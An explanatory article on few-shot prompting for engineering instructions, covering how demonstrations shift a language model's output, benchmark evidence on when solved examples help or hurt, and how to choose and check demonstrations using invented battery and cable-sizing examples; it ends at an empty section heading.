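# Few-shot prompting for engineering instructions, and how it fails under distribution shift

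## How a list of solved problems makes a language model write instructions

A language model is a program that continues text. In few-shot prompting, the user gives it a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one of the same kind, and the model continues from there. If the solved problems are about sizing batteries and each ends in numbered steps, the model will usually write numbered steps for sizing the last battery. The user does not change the model itself and often does not name the task. Researchers first studied the method on trivia, translation and arithmetic, but it also produces technical instructions, which are ordered steps, with quantities and conditions, for building, sizing, repairing or operating something.

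### Next-token prediction and the few-shot prompt

The text that a user gives to a language model is the prompt. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. A page of instructions takes several hundred such rounds. If a solution y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, its probability is a product:

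P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | prompt, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Every step of a procedure therefore depends on the prompt and on all the steps before it. A wrong number in step 2 becomes part of the text the model uses to write step 3.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (billions of internal numbers) until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. A base model has had only this training. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. A reasoning model has had still more training, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), to work through a problem before it answers. The intermediate reasoning a model writes is called its chain of thought. Few-shot prompting was developed on base models, and most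 of the theory below is about them, although today's public assistants are instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

Here is an invented few-shot prompt:

> **Problem:** A 12 V pump draws 4 A for 5 hours a day. The battery may discharge to half its capacity. Which battery does it need?
> **Solution:** 1. Multiply current by time: 4 × 5 = 20 Ah. 2. Divide by 0.5: 40 Ah. 3. Choose a stock size of 40 Ah or more.
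>
> **Problem:** A 12 V lamp draws 2 A for 9 hours a night. The battery may discharge to half its capacity. Which battery does it need?
> **Solution:** 1. Multiply current by time: 2 × 9 = 18 Ah. 2. Divide by 0.5: 36 Ah. 3. Choose a stock size of 36 Ah or more.
>
> **Problem:** A 12 V fan draws 1.5 A for 8 hours a day. The battery may discharge to half its capacity. Which battery does it need?

The most likely continuation is a third solution, with 12 Ah in its first step and 24 Ah in its second. Each problem with its solution is a demonstration, and the unsolved problem at the end is the target problem. A zero-shot prompt states the target problem without any demonstrations. In-context learning is the general term for a model adapting to a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights.

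*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes the same layout as ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁), where a single rule g turns every problem xᵢ into its answer yᵢ. Given the pairs, the model has to produce g(xₙ₊₁). Here each x and each y is one vocabulary item, so the model can answer with a single prediction. This is typical of the theoretical work, so its results may not apply to a forty-step repair procedure.

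### GPT-3 and the first trials

The method became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights that is now of historical interest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task, retraining it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead tested GPT-3 without changing its weights. They used more than two dozen datasets and three conditions: an instruction only, one demonstration, or as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's 2,048-token limit, which was about 10 to 100.

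On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. With many demonstrations, it matched or beat fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. Across the datasets, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results was often wider for larger models.

Brown and colleagues described this as learning in two loops, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses the description. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, which runs while the model reads a prompt, the demonstrations change the model's internal representations of the text but not its weights. This description covers where the adaptation happens, but not how much of the task the model learns from the demonstrations and how much it had already learned.

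### Finding a known task or learning a new one

Ten French sentences with English translations are too few to teach GPT-3 French. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) built their account of few-shot prompting on this observation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that the demonstrations often helped GPT-3 locate a task it had already learned in training, rather than teaching it the task. If so, other text that identifies the same task should work just as well.

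They tried this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3. One prompt had "French" and a colon before the phrase to translate, then "English" and a colon after it. Another described a masterful French translator flawlessly translating the phrase. They compared both with prompts in the style of Brown and colleagues. In the scores below, higher is better.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | 6.7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
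|---|---|---|---|
| Original style, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original style, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Original style, OpenAI's own figure | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, a prompt with just two language names and a colon scored higher than ten demonstrations in the original style, and adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt gained a tenth of a point. Adding a single demonstration made the translations worse. Reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of a continuous story, so its subject matter appeared in the translation of the next phrase. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* acknowledges that it tested only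 one task, chosen for illustration, on a limited budget. In its table, the prompt with 64 demonstrations scored highest of all. Those examples may specify the expected style of translation better than a colon does, or they may teach the model something, but the table doesn't show which.

Their practical advice follows from the same account. A base model's output reflects all the ways a writer might continue the prompt, so a good prompt has to fit the wanted continuation and be inconsistent with unwanted ones. Long runs of demonstrations help because, after many instances of one pattern, hardly anything but another instance is plausible. In the battery prompt, the word "Solution:" after the last problem would help exclude unwanted continuations, since without it a fourth problem could plausibly come next.

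The opposing account holds that a model can learn a new rule from its demonstrations. The best early evidence comes from word puzzles that Brown and colleagues made up to test this. In one, a random punctuation mark or space separates the letters of a word, and the model has to recover the word. GPT-3 solved about 8% of these with an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration and 67% with a hundred. The training text is unlikely to contain such artificial puzzles, though the researchers could not rule it out, and they concluded that GPT-3 did appear to learn the task while reading the prompt. But when GPT-3 had to restore words spelled backwards, it solved under 1% in all three conditions, because it had no means of carrying out even this simple rule.

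Brown and colleagues thought that tasks lie along a spectrum, from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from nothing, and recent work on the insides of models supports something like this. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They found that one set of heads specialises in recognising the task and another in learning it. The first set moves the model's internal state into the region that corresponds to the task, and the second turns the state within that region toward the correct answer. Experiments that disabled heads or altered the prompt showed that the two sets work largely independently. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) studies representations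 of a task that form as the demonstrations accumulate. Researchers can transfer these representations so that the model performs the task with no demonstrations or instructions in its prompt. Recognition and learning therefore each explain part of what models do with demonstrations, at least for the short-answer tasks used in such experiments.

Engineering prompts also draw on both. The rule in the battery example (current times time, divided by the usable fraction) appears in many textbooks, so two demonstrations mostly show the model which rule to apply and how to lay it out. A company's private rule, such as its installers always adding a quarter to the calculated capacity, isn't in any textbook, so the model can only get it from the demonstrations if the prompt doesn't state it.

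### A manual or a forum thread

Brown and colleagues had a problem generating news stories that illustrates what locating a task involves. When they gave GPT-3 the proposed first sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and follow-up tweets. Its training text contained relatively little news, and a single sentence like that could easily be a tweet. When the researchers put three complete news articles before it in the prompt, GPT-3 reliably produced articles. The topic was the same, but the three examples had made a news article a far more probable continuation than a series of tweets.

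Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into mathematics. They suppose that a hidden "concept" lies behind every training document and governs how its text runs on. A biography on Wikipedia, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next token well, a model must work out from the text so far which concept is at work, and a model that has acquired this habit will apply it to a list of demonstrations too. For a finite list of kinds of document, their equation reads:

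P(answer | prompt) = Σ over kinds of P(answer | kind, prompt) × P(kind | prompt)

The probability of the answer given the prompt is a weighted average of how probable the answer would be in each kind of document that the prompt might belong to. Each kind's weight is P(kind | prompt), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the kind's prior probability, P(kind), times the probability that a document of that kind would contain the prompt.

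As a made-up example, suppose a text containing solved engineering problems is either a careful manual, with prior probability 0.2, or a casual forum thread, with prior probability 0.8. Each entry is careful with probability 0.9 in a manual and 0.3 in a thread. If the prompt contains three careful demonstrations, the manual has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.1458 and the thread 0.8 × 0.3³ = 0.0216, so the probability of "manual" is 0.1458 / 0.1674, or 87%. If one of the three is sloppy instead, the weights become 0.2 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0162 and 0.8 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.0504, and the probability of "manual" falls to 24%, slightly above the prior of 20%.

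| Demonstrations | Probability of "manual" | Probability that the next entry is careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% |
| One careful | 43% | 56% |
| Two careful | 69% | 72% |
| Three careful | 87% | 82% |
| Two careful, one sloppy | 24% | 45% |

The right-hand column comes from the formula. For three careful demonstrations, the result is 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.82. A sloppy entry shifts the odds more than a careful one in this example because manuals so rarely contain sloppy entries. A careful entry multiplies the odds of "manual" by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, while a sloppy one divides them by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. With one sloppy entry in the prompt, the user needs five careful ones to do better than with three careful ones alone. The right-hand column can never pass 90%, however many demonstrations the user adds, because only 90% of the entries in manuals are careful.

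Xie and colleagues prove that in their setting the weight of every wrong concept approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the misleading evidence at its edges. The edges mislead because a prompt can jump from "Albert Einstein was German" straight to Mahatma Gandhi, where a real biography would go on to Einstein's occupation, and each such jump counts as evidence against the right concept. They measure the evidence inside a demonstration by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an entry's probability under the right concept and under a rival. For manual against thread it is 0.9 × ln 3 − 0.1 × ln 7, about 0.79 per entry. Longer demonstrations carry more evidence because the wording of the problem counts as well as the answer. Engineering prompts probably suffer less from the jumps than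 lists of famous names do, since textbooks also print one worked problem after another.

Xie and colleagues also tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts, and found that accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. When they trained on documents from a single concept, extra demonstrations did not improve accuracy, because the models had never needed to infer a concept. The smallest of these models had 28 million weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes demonstrations as activating the right part of a model's stored knowledge, and reports that in-context learning originally emerged at around 100 billion weights. The two figures are compatible if in-context learning depends on a model's size relative to the variety of its training text, which is how Xie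 and colleagues explain their success at a small scale.

The small models failed completely on prompts built on concepts that were absent from the training documents. The formula predicts this, because a kind of document with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. The result may not hold everywhere. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, generalised to classes of function absent from their training.

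### Where the formula stops being reliable

The manual-or-thread calculation assumes that entries are independent once the kind of document is fixed. Real entries are correlated, since an author who skips the units in one solution will tend to skip them in the next. The assumption also implies that the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter, but in the artificial-text experiments accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples.

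Language models may not perform Bayesian inference at all. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction, which statisticians call the martingale property. In the example, the next entry will be careful with probability 42%, which raises the probability of "manual" from 20% to 43%, or sloppy with probability 58%, which lowers it to 3%, and the weighted average of the two outcomes is again 20%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models for use in statistics, cites evidence that language models violate this property, and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian in the strict sense. The formula is best used to describe the direction in which a prompt shifts a base model's output, not to calculate the size of the shift.

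This account fits instruction-tuned and reasoning models even more loosely, because their further training rewards helpful or correct answers, whatever document the prompt resembles. Raising the prior reproduces part of this effect. If "manual" starts at 95% instead of 20%, its probability is 96% after two careful demonstrations and one sloppy one. An assistant trained this way may well answer a badly spelled forum question with a tidy procedure. But reinforcement learning does more than shift a prior over existing documents, since it can make a model likely to produce a long chain of thought unlike anything in a manual or forum thread.

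"Careful" in the example describes a manner of writing. This matters to anyone who intends to follow the output, because a solution can number its steps, carry its units throughout and still be wrong. Demonstrations can make careful writing likely, but they do not supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### What the model can do and what the prompt asks for

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), wrote about this gap in a 2020 essay on GPT-3. He separated two questions. The first is how closely GPT-3's text matches realistic human writing. This is a matter of capability, and a larger model with more data will do better at it. The second is whether human writing that began with the prompt would be likely to contain what the user wants. This depends on the prompt, and Wentworth counted it as an alignment problem. To tell the two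 apart, he asked whether better prediction would fix the failure. A perfect predictor of text, shown the opening of a casual forum thread, would continue it as a casual forum thread, mistakes included. In the formula, the prompt mainly affects P(kind | prompt), while the information about batteries that the model learned in training affects P(answer | kind, prompt).

A commenter objected that this was not new. Giving a system a few examples so that it can work out the request is programming by example, also known as supervised learning, and researchers had long combined it with learning from large amounts of unlabelled data. The commenter considered GPT-3's use of running text for its examples a product detail, since OpenAI could also offer a version that accepts a list of paired inputs and outputs. Wentworth replied that good tools already existed for problems people can easily state as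 such pairs, and that the hard part is everything else people want. Asked whether a written specification might work instead, he said that software developers who write a specification and have someone implement it in one go, without feedback, usually get poor results. The commenter replied that a user who dislikes the result can change the specification and run the model again with almost no effort.

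The commenter seems right about battery sizing, where two or three solved cases determine the rule and "learning from examples" describes the situation well enough. A repair procedure is closer to what Wentworth had in mind, because it may depend on precautions that none of the demonstrations needed, such as isolating the supply or letting the casing cool. Easy retries help a programmer, who can run the code and see it fail, but they help much less where the first sign of a wrong instruction is a damaged pump. Instruction tuning has since narrowed the gap that Wentworth described, and a model given a plain request now usually attempts the task. The user still controls how correct, clear, relevant and representative the demonstrations and the problem statement are.

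Demonstrations come from problems that somebody has already solved, so they may not represent the target problem, whose solution isn't in the prompt. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that a model or prompt was fitted to and the case it is now applied to. Under input shift, the same rule still applies, but the quantities or conditions lie outside the earlier range. For example, if the load in the battery prompt is a 15 A refrigeration unit that runs for 20 hours, multiplying current by time and dividing by one half still works, and gives 600 Ah. Under task shift, the target problem needs a different rule. If the battery has to start an engine, which takes 300 A for five seconds, the same two steps give about 0.8 Ah. That answer is in the right format but useless, because a starter battery is limited by the current it can deliver at once, not the charge it stores.

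## Whether to put solved problems in the prompt, and how many

The first decision in writing a prompt for technical instructions is whether to include demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt takes the least work to write, since it needs only the target problem and a description of the answer the user wants. A few-shot prompt also needs a handful of correct solutions, and the model may copy features of them that the user didn't mean as part of the pattern. A many-shot prompt contains dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Finding and checking a hundred correct solutions costs far more than adding them to a request. At 600 tokens each, they add 60,000 tokens, which costs six cents per request if the developer charges one dollar per million.

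Demonstrations may improve the form or correctness of the answer. In 2022, researchers found that demonstrations with written-out reasoning made models reason before answering, and then that the sentence "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without demonstrations. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models now write out their steps without being asked. This removes one of the original reasons for using demonstrations.

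### Format and correctness in mathematics

For some time, a scoring error made demonstrations look more useful than they were. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified the error in tests of instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024, on GSM8K's 1,319 grade-school word problems and MATH's 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. On GSM8K, the usual scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it marked some correct boxed answers wrong. Demonstrations that ended in "So the answer is" led models to put the answer last, where the software could score it correctly. The demonstrations still raised the score when the researchers replaced each question and its reasoning with "xxx" and kept only that closing phrase. The benefit disappeared when they removed the phrase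 too.

With corrected scoring, most of the stronger models did no better with eight demonstrations than zero-shot, whichever of seven methods chose the demonstrations. When the researchers varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, the occasional gains were about 0.2 percentage points, and on MATH nearly every few-shot prompt scored lower than the zero-shot one. Older or very small models, including Llama 2 7B from 2023 and Llama 3.2 1B, clearly benefited. One large model, Qwen2.5 72B, also benefited in one setting, beating its zero-shot score on MATH when it saw six solutions written by a stronger model.

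Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the content of demonstrations. Qwen2.5 72B could still match its score after they replaced half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX". But "ignore" seems too strong, because they also found that demonstrations changed which problems a model got wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the problems it missed were the same. A user can run both prompts and trust an answer more when they agree. At most 8% of the agreed answers here could have been wrong, compared with 14% of all the answers without demonstrations.

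Pushkin and colleagues found a real loss in one model. They tested three 2024 models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on GSM8K, using randomly chosen demonstrations and averaging over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For prompts with demonstrations, it shows each model's best result with 1 to 16 of them.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
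| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Demonstrations from the benchmark | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as demonstrations | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when its prompt included solutions from the benchmark. It is tuned for mathematics and is not a reasoning model, although Pushkin and colleagues call it reasoning-specialised. They write that Qwen lost about five points, but their table shows a loss of only one. Llama gained thirteen points from demonstrations and slightly more from a single sentence.

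They explain the pattern as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A demonstration guides the model toward working in steps, but it also makes the model adapt to someone else's style and layout. If the model already works in steps, the demonstration only distracts it. The fourth row of the table supports this, because Mathstral recovered nearly all of its loss when the demonstrations were solutions it had written itself.

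Their results also show the scoring problem. When software searched for the benchmark's own answer format, Qwen scored 3.0% with one demonstration and 81.1% with sixteen. When the researchers had the model restate its final answer as a plain number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one demonstration and 84.5% with sixteen. The additional demonstrations had taught the model where to put the answer, but its accuracy on the mathematics fell slightly.

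### Reasoning models and an invented game

Neither of these studies measured how demonstrations affect a reasoning model. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models and twelve other models, the newest from mid-2025. Each question described a penalty shootout shot by shot, with five shots per side, and asked who won. The prompt stated one of seven versions of the rules. One version was ordinary football, while in others a team scored by missing the net or won by having the lowest score. Each model answered 100 questions per version without demonstrations and 100 with three correct question-and-answer pairs. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without demonstrations to 81.8% with them.

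The comparison isn't quite fair, because the few-shot questions came from the harder half of the zero-shot ones. This probably accounts for part of the fall in the weaker models' scores, but it can hardly explain the fall in the two reasoning models' scores, since both had answered every zero-shot question correctly. With demonstrations, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, and the other reasoning model, a version of Llama adapted by Nvidia, scored as low as 94%. The strange rules weren't the main cause either, since the average score fell by 11.8 points even under ordinary football rules.

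The effect varied widely between models. With demonstrations, Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7% in the version where a shot that misses the net scores, while GPT-4.1 mini rose from 78% to 98% in the version where the lowest score wins. Most models got worse, even though the demonstrations were correct and followed the same rules as the target question. Albright and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the question-and-answer layout may have been unfamiliar to the models.

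### Tasks where demonstrations helped

The largest gains come from a task closer to engineering. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images that materials scientists use, such as electron micrographs and diffraction patterns. They built 506 of the questions from three existing collections of labelled micrographs. On these, human experts scored 88.93%, and six of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

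| Model | No demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.17 | 68.97 | 70.55 | 68.38 | 73.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.71 | 71.54 | 69.76 | 72.92 | 75.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.59 | 42.69 | 76.09 | 78.26 | 61.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.53 | 37.15 | 35.38 | 44.86 | 45.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.80 | 55.93 | 54.94 | 56.13 | 49.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.66 | 34.19 | 38.34 | 32.41 | 34.58 |

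GPT-4o gained 21 points, but most of the gain came from a single task, distinguishing three microstructures of a titanium alloy. Two demonstrations raised its score on that task from 60.30% to 87.64%. On the other 994 questions, which Lai and colleagues drew from journal articles, sixteen demonstrations raised its score only from 62.58% to 65.19%. Demonstrations probably helped more on the alloy task because they resembled the target question more closely. The alloy questions all use the same three labels, so a solved one shows what an image with a given label looks like. The journal questions come from hundreds of different figures, so the answer to one seldom helps with another.

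The table also shows that no number of demonstrations suits every model. GPT-4o got about four-fifths of its gain from the first two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with two than with none, did best with eight, and lost 17 points between eight and sixteen. Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored lower with any number than with none. Two older models, both versions of LLaVA-1.5, gave no valid answers with eight or sixteen demonstrations, and Lai and colleagues suspect that the prompts were too long for them. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's models handle far longer prompts. But neither this study nor that of Pushkin and colleagues tested more than sixteen demonstrations, so they give no evidence that hundreds would help.

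Demonstrations can also clarify an ambiguous request. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on inferences from rules that allow exceptions. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", for example, one may reasonably infer that Tweety flies, although Tweety could be a penguin. The models had to answer yes or no, and a model that misinterprets the kind of inference in question may well answer as if exceptions were impossible. Solved examples show what counts as a reasonable inference.

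Weaker models gained the most from demonstrations. Ten of the 28 models scored below 60% without them, on a task where guessing would score 50%. All ten improved with demonstrations, by an average of 14.6 points. Llama 2 Chat 7B rose from 51.16% to 79.90%. The other eighteen models, which started at 78% or higher, improved by an average of only 1.6 points, and six of them got worse. Claude 3 Opus had the highest zero-shot score, 96.51%, and lost 6.81 points. These stronger models had little room to improve, which could explain their small gains but not the losses.

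### What developers advise

Anthropic recommends examples more readily than OpenAI has for its reasoning models. In June 2024, Anthropic's documentation page *Multishot prompting* equated more examples with better performance. In June 2026, Anthropic advised using three to five examples and wrote that a few good ones could "dramatically improve accuracy and consistency". By September, its *Prompting best practices* still described examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, but no longer used the word "dramatically".

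OpenAI advised users of its o-series, the reasoning models it released in 2024 and 2025, to start without examples and add them as needed. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, the company also told users to leave out "think step by step", because the models had already been trained to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommended GPT-5.5 as a default and noted that reasoning models and GPT models might need different prompts. OpenAI also says on a help page that newer models tend to be easier to prompt.

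The two companies differ mainly on where to start. Anthropic's point about format agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found. Its claim about accuracy has less support, since Claude 3 Opus got worse with demonstrations on the inference questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swung between large gains and losses on the micrographs. Both models date from 2024, though, and their successors may behave differently. The same applies to OpenAI's models, because GPT-4o is several generations older than GPT-5.5.

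### Starting without demonstrations, then comparing

For a capable current model, the evidence favours trying a zero-shot prompt first, as long as it states everything the user can put into words. For the fan in the earlier battery example, an installer might write:

> Size the battery for a 12 V fan that draws 1.5 A for 8 hours a day. The battery may discharge to half its capacity. Add a 25% margin and choose a stock size (28, 33 or 40 Ah). Answer in numbered steps with units.

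One sentence in the prompt can state the company's private margin without a solved problem, but it leaves unclear what the margin applies to. The fan needs 24 Ah. Adding a quarter to that gives 30 Ah, so the installer would fit the 33 Ah battery. Rounding up to the 28 Ah battery first and then adding a quarter gives 35 Ah, so the installer would need the 40 Ah battery. An installer who notices the ambiguity can reword the sentence, but one who has always done the calculation the same way may not notice it. In that case, a solved problem from the company's files still shows the convention, as long as the two readings give different results for that problem.

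Demonstrations are therefore worth adding when the zero-shot answer has the wrong format or level of detail, or when it breaks a local convention that is hard to state. Two or three are a reasonable start, though the choice of examples matters as much as the number. If they help, the user can add more until the results stop improving.

A user can find out whether solved problems help by testing the few-shot and zero-shot prompts on the same set of problems with known answers. Correctness and format need separate scores, because a better layout may otherwise be mistaken for better engineering. The most informative problems are those the model solves with only one of the prompts. Suppose that out of twenty problems, the model solves three only with the few-shot prompt and one only with the zero-shot prompt. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the few-shot prompt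 would still occur 31% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the solved problems help. A split of six to none in its favour would occur less than 2% of the time.

The comparison is worth repeating whenever the developer updates the model. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's tests, demonstrations raised the score of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 16.27 points, from 78.24%, but lowered the score of the August version by 0.66 points, from 89.03%.

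## Choosing and writing the solved problems

Once a user has decided to include demonstrations, someone has to pick them from old jobs, check them and write them out. Here is a weak result, an invented prompt for choosing copper cable:

> **Problem:** A 230 V heater draws 13 A through a 10 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?
> **Solution:** 1.5 mm².
>
> **Problem:** A 230 V oven draws 24 A through a 12 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?
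> **Solution:** 4 mm².
>
> **Problem:** A 12 V pump draws 10 A through a 10 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?

Both answers are correct under made-up current ratings: 15 A for 1.5 mm², 20 A for 2.5 mm², 27 A for 4 mm² and 34 A for 6 mm². Each time, the writer chose the smallest size rated for the current. The prompt doesn't state this rule or the ratings. It also leaves out the voltage lost along the cable, which matters far more for a 12 V pump than for a 230 V heater.

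### Which problems to pick

Picking the solved problems whose wording is closest to the target's, the obvious method, can do worse than picking at random. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on seven sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbol puzzles, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with two solved problems per prompt. The two most similar problems did worse than two random ones on six of the sets and tied on the seventh. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the scores were 67.7% with similar problems and 76.0% with random ones. One possible reason is that two problems close to the target are also close to each other, so the second adds little.

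Liang and colleagues then used the model's failures to choose demonstrations. They had the model solve half of each set without demonstrations and sorted the problems by whether it got them right. For each new target, they found the most similar problem the model had got wrong, then put the correctly solved problem most similar to that failure into the prompt. When they chose both demonstrations this way, the last-letter score rose to 83.3%, but on the other sets the method gained at most 2.3 points over the best alternative. They report that their method scored highest on all seven sets, but this is true only if one picks the better of its two variants for each set after seeing the scores.

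The idea is easy to copy, even if the gain is modest. A user can keep a list of problems the model got wrong and, when a new problem resembles one of them, add a correct solution of that kind to the prompt. If the model once ignored voltage drop on a long cable run to a garden shed, a solved problem in which length determined the cable size is more useful than another one about a short heater cable.

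Sometimes no solved problem on file is close to the new one. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested demonstrations borrowed from another field, such as logic questions placed before mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed fairly steady when the model wrote out its full reasoning, but the change of field did much more harm when prompts asked for heavily shortened reasoning. Borrowing between two sets of mathematics problems generally worked more reliably than borrowing between logic and common sense.

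Poorly chosen demonstrations are hard to detect from the output because the layout is usually right. The sign to look for is a solution that works through the quantity that determined the answers in the demonstrations (here, current) but leaves out the one that determines the answer to the target problem.

### Wrong labels and wrong steps

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that demonstrations with wrong answers could help almost as much as correct ones. They tested six language models, up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets in which the answer was one of a few options, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The prompts usually held sixteen demonstrations. When Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The model GPT-J lost more,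 nearly ten points on classification, when every answer was wrong.

Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the reviews with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels.

Random labels did little harm because the demonstrations only had to indicate a task the models had already learned. Even with random labels, the demonstrations show what kind of text to expect, which words count as answers and how to format those answers. Also, the answer to one review is not part of the answer to the next.

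The model reuses the formula, constants and margins in a worked solution. For example, the voltage drop in a two-wire cable is 2 × length × current × resistivity / area, where the 2 is there because the current flows out and back. If the writer of a demonstration forgets the 2, the calculated drop for a 24 A oven on 30 m of 4 mm² cable, with a resistivity of 0.021 Ω·mm²/m, is 3.8 V instead of 7.6 V. With a limit of 3% of 230 V, or 6.9 V, a cable that should fail now passes. The model may well copy the incorrect formula into the next solution, where the units still work out and every later step builds on the error.

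The early evidence for this kind of copying comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Its developers gave it prompts containing subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often, along with an instruction to write correct code. Codex produced more bugs than it did after clean code, so it was capable of writing better code. The developers considered whether the prompts were too unlike the training data, but thought this unlikely because that data was full of similar mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the gap between buggy and clean prompts widened as the models grew, although larger models still wrote more correct code in both cases. The paper's explanation is that buggy code tends to precede more buggy code in the training text, which is the same logic as the manual-or-thread calculation.

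Recovery can be rare once the solution contains an error. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that four small models, asked to finish a half-written program, succeeded 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when the given half was sound and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The models had to build on the faulty lines, as a model does after copying a wrong formula into step 2 of its solution. A flawed demonstration alone doesn't force a model to do this. Reasoning models, which can go back over their work before answering, may do much better.

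Huang and colleagues found less copying than these results suggest. They damaged the reasoning in their demonstrations by deleting, repeating or shuffling steps, shifting numbers slightly, or changing "therefore" to "however". Qwen2.5 7B lost little accuracy when it wrote out full reasoning, but lost more when the prompt required very short reasoning, especially in mathematics. These errors were random, though, so they did not reinforce one another, and the model could already do the arithmetic. If every demonstration omits the same factor of 2, the omission looks like a rule. An error in a company's private margin is riskier still, because the model cannot correct it from outside knowledge.

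It therefore makes sense to recalculate each solution before using it, starting with anything they all share. If several outputs contain the same mistake, the demonstrations are the first thing to check. Including a wrong solution as a warning seems less useful than including a correct one. Liang and colleagues tested prompts with one correct and one incorrect example, each labelled as such, and these never scored higher than prompts with two similar correct examples.

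### Correct demonstrations that mislead

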